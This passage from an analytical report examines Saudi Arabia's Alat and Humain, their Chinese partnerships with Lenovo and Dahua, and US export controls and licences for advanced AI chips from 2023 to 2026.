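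Lenovo's technology, however, is closer than Dahua's to what US chip controls restrict. Dahua's cameras raise questions about surveillance and human rights, but a camera factory is not an obvious way to obtain advanced AI chips. Lenovo makes servers, and servers for training AI models contain the chips that the October 2023 rule covers. Xu calls Lenovo a Beijing-based company, although its legal seat is in Hong Kong. If US officials had treated Beijing as its headquarters, its Riyadh subsidiary would have faced a presumption of denial when it ordered the most advanced chips. Lenovo's announcements mention servers but do not say that the Riyadh plant will build them for AI training.

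Alat also had more control over its smaller partnership, with Dahua. As majority owner of AIVisio, it could probably have halted the camera venture if Washington had objected, at a cost of at most $200 million. It had ten times as much money at stake with Lenovo and much less say over the factory, so Midha's offer was easier to carry out with Dahua than with Lenovo.

### Has Alat been asked to divest, or done so?

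Lenovo's filings and the 2026 reports about its plant mention neither an American request that Alat end either partnership nor a sale by Alat. This is only weak evidence that neither happened. PIF owns all of Alat, so Alat has no other shareholders to inform, and US officials had pressed G42 privately before newspapers found out. Alat could also have sold its bonds privately. Lenovo's July 2026 notice confirms that the bonds existed, but not who held them.

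There is better evidence that the partnership with Lenovo continued. At the laptop's launch in August 2026, Alat's acting chief executive, Mohammed Al Dawood, praised what he called a long-term partnership, Al Eqtisadiah reported. He also said the industrial skills and knowledge the two companies were developing should remain in Saudi Arabia. He would have been unlikely to say this if Alat had been preparing to end the partnership under American pressure.

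No comparable statement is available for Dahua. If Alat did abandon the camera factory, that would have fulfilled Midha's pledge if it acted because Washington objected, but not if it was only trying to save money.

Dahua and Lenovo are the two Chinese partners whose agreements with Alat are best documented. Alat may have others, and it could easily have Chinese suppliers, since manufacturers seldom announce where they buy their parts.

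## American chips, Humain and Alat's retreat, 2024 to 2026

### The American partners Midha promised

Midha offered to divest from China while he was trying to recruit American companies. Rai reported on the news site Zawya that Alat would form partnerships with two US technology firms by the end of June 2024 and invest alongside a US investment firm. Midha would not name the firms or their sectors. Alat had also launched an AI infrastructure unit at the Milken conference that week, and American suppliers would be hard to avoid in that business.

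Web searches found no announcement of the two partnerships or the joint investment, by the deadline or later. The investment could have gone ahead without an announcement, since private firms need not publicise such deals. The lack of an announcement is harder to explain for the partnerships, because Midha had said Alat would announce them.

Alat already had one American partner. Carrier, which makes heating and cooling equipment, had agreed in February to build a factory and research centre with Alat, and expected the project to create more than 5,000 jobs (Carrier, 2024). But that deal was three months old when Midha spoke, so it cannot be one of the two he had in mind. *Saudi’s $100 billion electronics fund removes head, drops chip ambitions* (Martin, 2026) lists later deals involving air conditioners, robots, surveillance equipment, Lenovo's computers and the German lift maker TK Elevator,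 but the list does not help identify those two.

The missing partners may have been chip companies, though nobody involved has confirmed this. Midha said at Alat's launch that the company would make a semiconductor investment in 2024 and was already talking to potential partners. Martin reports that several such attempts failed.

### A worldwide chip rule, withdrawn after four months

Saudi Arabia got American AI chips by another route, after US policy had changed twice. On 15 January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms. Saudi Arabia was in the middle tier, below a small group of close American allies and above China and other embargoed countries. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

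Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials not to apply it. The Bureau of Industry and Security complained in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", and promised a replacement.

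On the same day, the bureau also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and on the consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models. A Gulf buyer could reasonably conclude that American chips would become easier to get and that Huawei's would be a liability.

Saudi buyers still needed licences. The US government did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long period in which companies could not be sure which parts still applied. In practice, Washington decided on large Gulf orders one company at a time.

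### Humain becomes the buyer

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain on 12 May 2025, the day before President Trump began a tour of the Gulf and the Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal. PIF owns just over half of Humain and Aramco owns the rest. Humain planned to fill data centres with American chips, whereas Alat had hoped to make chips in the kingdom. This made Humain an easier partner for Washington, because American companies could sell it finished chips without handing over manufacturing know-how, while a chip factory would have needed years of technology transfer.

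Humain's largest early agreements were with Nvidia and AMD, and it later signed one with Qualcomm, an American company best known for phone chips. The first two rows of the table date from May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the Qualcomm deal and a partnership with the chip startup Groq that November. Companies measure data centres by the electricity they can draw, in megawatts (MW).

| Supplier | Announced scale | Timetable |
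|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | up to 500 MW, with several hundred thousand chips | five years |
| AMD | 500 MW, at a cost of $10 billion | five years |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW | starting in 2026 |

Nvidia said the first phase would use 18,000 of its GB300 chips, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. AMD said its first deployments were already under way "across key global regions", so some of the computing power in its deal may be outside Saudi Arabia.

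The companies announced these plans before the US government had licensed the exports. In October 2025, five months later, Humain was still waiting for approval.

### Amin's promise about Huawei

On 29 October 2025, Bloomberg published Tareq Amin's promise not to buy from Huawei: "In our case, I will never do that." Amin was confident that Washington would approve the chips because he had given American officials detailed guarantees, including this one.

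Midha and Amin both ran PIF companies that wanted American technology, and both offered to give up some ties to China, but their promises had little else in common.

| | Midha, May 2024 | Amin, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | chief executive of Alat | chief executive of Humain |
| What he ruled out | keeping Chinese investments | buying Huawei equipment |
| Condition | if the partnerships became a problem for the US | none |
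| Part of guarantees to US officials | no public evidence that it was | yes, by his own account |

Amin spoke only for Humain, saying "in our case", so other Saudi companies could go on buying from Huawei. His promise also did not cover other Chinese suppliers. Midha's offer would have covered all of Alat's Chinese partnerships if it had taken effect.

Amin's promise was firmer because it applied at once and did not depend on anyone deciding there was a problem. But it was in effect part of an exchange for American chips. If Washington had refused them, Humain would have had a strong reason to consider Huawei's, and it is hard to know how long Amin would have kept his promise of "never".

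Humain was also giving up little. It planned to spend billions of dollars on Nvidia and AMD chips, so it had little need for Huawei's, and the American guidance of May 2025 had already made Huawei's chips risky to use. Midha, by contrast, was offering to give up partnerships that Alat had already announced or was negotiating.

The fourth difference matters most. Amin said he had made his promise to US officials while they were considering a licence for his company. They could refuse that licence if they did not believe him, or withhold later ones if he broke his word. There is no public evidence that any licence depended on Midha's offer.

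### The November 2025 licence

Three weeks after Amin's interview, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, dates the statement to 19 November. The word "equivalent" suggests that the department set the limit by computing power, in which case Humain might be able to use part of its allowance for another maker's chips.

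The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them in its statement. It said only that the Bureau of Industry and Security was "engaging" with the companies on these and would monitor compliance, so they may still have been working out the details. The statement does not mention Huawei, and Amin's interview therefore remains the best public evidence that Humain's Chinese suppliers came up in the talks.

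The conditions applied to Humain and G42, and the statement did not require PIF to sell Chinese investments held through its other companies. By then, Alat had held its $2 billion of Lenovo bonds for ten months. That investment did not stop American officials from licensing tens of thousands of advanced chips for Humain, which PIF also controlled. This is fairly strong evidence that the kingdom did not have to carry out Midha's pledge to get American chips.

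On the same day, Humain announced a plan to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. The 35,000 chips covered by the licence were about 6 per cent of that number. But Humain had revised its plan to include data centres in the United States, and chips that stay there need no export licence, so it needed licences for only some of the 600,000. Elon Musk's company xAI also agreed to develop a 500 MW data centre with Humain in Saudi Arabia.

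The Middle East Institute's policy memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approval as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy", in which the Trump administration uses access to chips to build alliances. It also treats the approval as a regulatory precedent. For Saudi Arabia the precedent was incomplete, because Humain would have to seek approval again for its next large shipment.

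### The position in late 2026

On 10 July 2026 the United States let the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI, received the same exemption. The change did not extend to Saudi Arabia.

*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department justified the decision by citing Emirati help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February, as well as trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, thought it unclear what Washington had received in return. G42 had cut its Chinese ties, while Alat had only offered to. G42's break with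 China probably made the decision easier to defend, but it was at most one consideration among several.

Humain kept planning under the licensing system, and in October 2026 it and Nvidia announced a programme of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW. The first phase was due in the last quarter of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) adds that 50 MW of this was for an unnamed American customer. That should ease worries about Chinese companies renting at least that part of the capacity.

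The new programme would use about a sixth of the 500 MW that Nvidia and Humain had announced in May 2025. The 2025 licence would cover its 27,000 chips on their own. If they are in addition to the 18,000 planned for the first phase, Humain would need further approval for about 10,000 of the 45,000 total, unless another company's licence covered some. It is unclear how many chips Humain had received by December 2026, or whether Washington had licensed more since the first approval.

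A new American rule then restricted remote use of advanced AI chips, which the 2023 rules had left largely unrestricted. The bureau announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and it took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers these chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

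As Morrison Foerster explain, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power that the bureau also used in 2023. An H100 chip scores roughly 15,800, so the limit works out as follows:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

Fewer of the newer Blackwell chips would reach the limit because they are more powerful. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share their resources as one network. The rule also covers later changes of use. If Humain filled a data centre with American chips for Saudi customers and then transferred them to a service for a large Chinese company, the transfer could need a licence. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

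The rule also restored the older country-group licence requirements that began to cover Saudi Arabia in 2023. It does not forbid a Saudi company from using a Chinese AI model. Fortune reported that Aramco has spoken openly about using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Running such a model for its own purposes differs from renting chips to DeepSeek, but it comes close to what the bureau warned about in May 2025.

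Humain could still find it harder to get American chips. Jensen Huang, who had personal relationships with Gulf leaders, left as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Hancock quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, as expecting Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to pay more attention to who uses the chips. In Congress, senior members of both parties were pressing for tighter chip controls, some through the annual defence bill.

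### Midha's dismissal and the end of Alat's chip plans

Alat dropped its plans to invest in semiconductor production while Humain was buying chips. Martin reported the decision in Semafor on 8 April 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said PIF had dismissed Midha earlier in the year, during a wider review of the kingdom's spending that had already ended some of its most ambitious projects. Alat reassigned its semiconductor team, and some people lost their jobs in the review.

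Martin's sources blamed competition for the failure of the chip plans. Governments in Asia, Europe and the United States were courting the same chipmakers, because the pandemic had shown how much the world relied on factories in Taiwan. Martin adds that a chip factory typically costs tens of billions of dollars and often needs large subsidies, which the kingdom found harder to afford when oil prices were low. The changes at Alat came before the war with Iran, so the attacks on Gulf industry did not cause them.

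Neither reason involves China, and the spending review is enough to explain the decision. Alat's Chinese partners might have deterred an American chipmaker choosing between Riyadh and, say, a subsidised site in Arizona, but no account of the failed talks reports this.

Muhammad Aldawood, PIF's head of industrials and mining, became acting chief executive. People Matters' *Alat appoints Dr. Muhammad Nasser Aldawood as Acting CEO amid leadership reshuffle* links his appointment to a broader effort to put Saudi executives in charge of national projects. That effort may have been another motive, but it would not explain why Alat dropped chips.

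Midha did not respond to Semafor. An Alat spokesperson confirmed Aldawood's appointment and said the company's "operations, partnerships, and strategic direction remain firmly in place". The claim about partnerships is more believable than the one about direction, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of semiconductors, one of the businesses Alat was founded to pursue. Martin's sources also said that Alat remained committed to its other electronics projects. Taken at face value, the spokesperson's statement meant that Alat was keeping its Chinese partners.

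The retreat also weakened Alat's reason to keep Midha's promise, because Alat had needed American help most for its chip factories. A company that makes computers, cameras and air conditioners can get much of what it needs outside the United States.

American chips could still become important to Alat through data centres. Martin reports that Alat was moving resources from semiconductors to the kingdom's plan to become a global data-centre hub. If Alat ends up supplying servers for Humain, and Lenovo makes them in Riyadh, American officials may question a Chinese company's role in the supply chain of a data centre full of licensed American chips. No such arrangement has yet been reported.

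PIF's strategy for 2026 to 2030 puts more weight on returns, efficient investment and private capital than the fund did during its rapid expansion, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund* (2026). Alat's original plan to invest $100 billion by 2030 dates from that expansion, though searches found no announcement that PIF had cut the figure. Aldawood was still acting chief executive when Lenovo showed its first Saudi-made laptop in August 2026, and no later report names a permanent successor to Midha.
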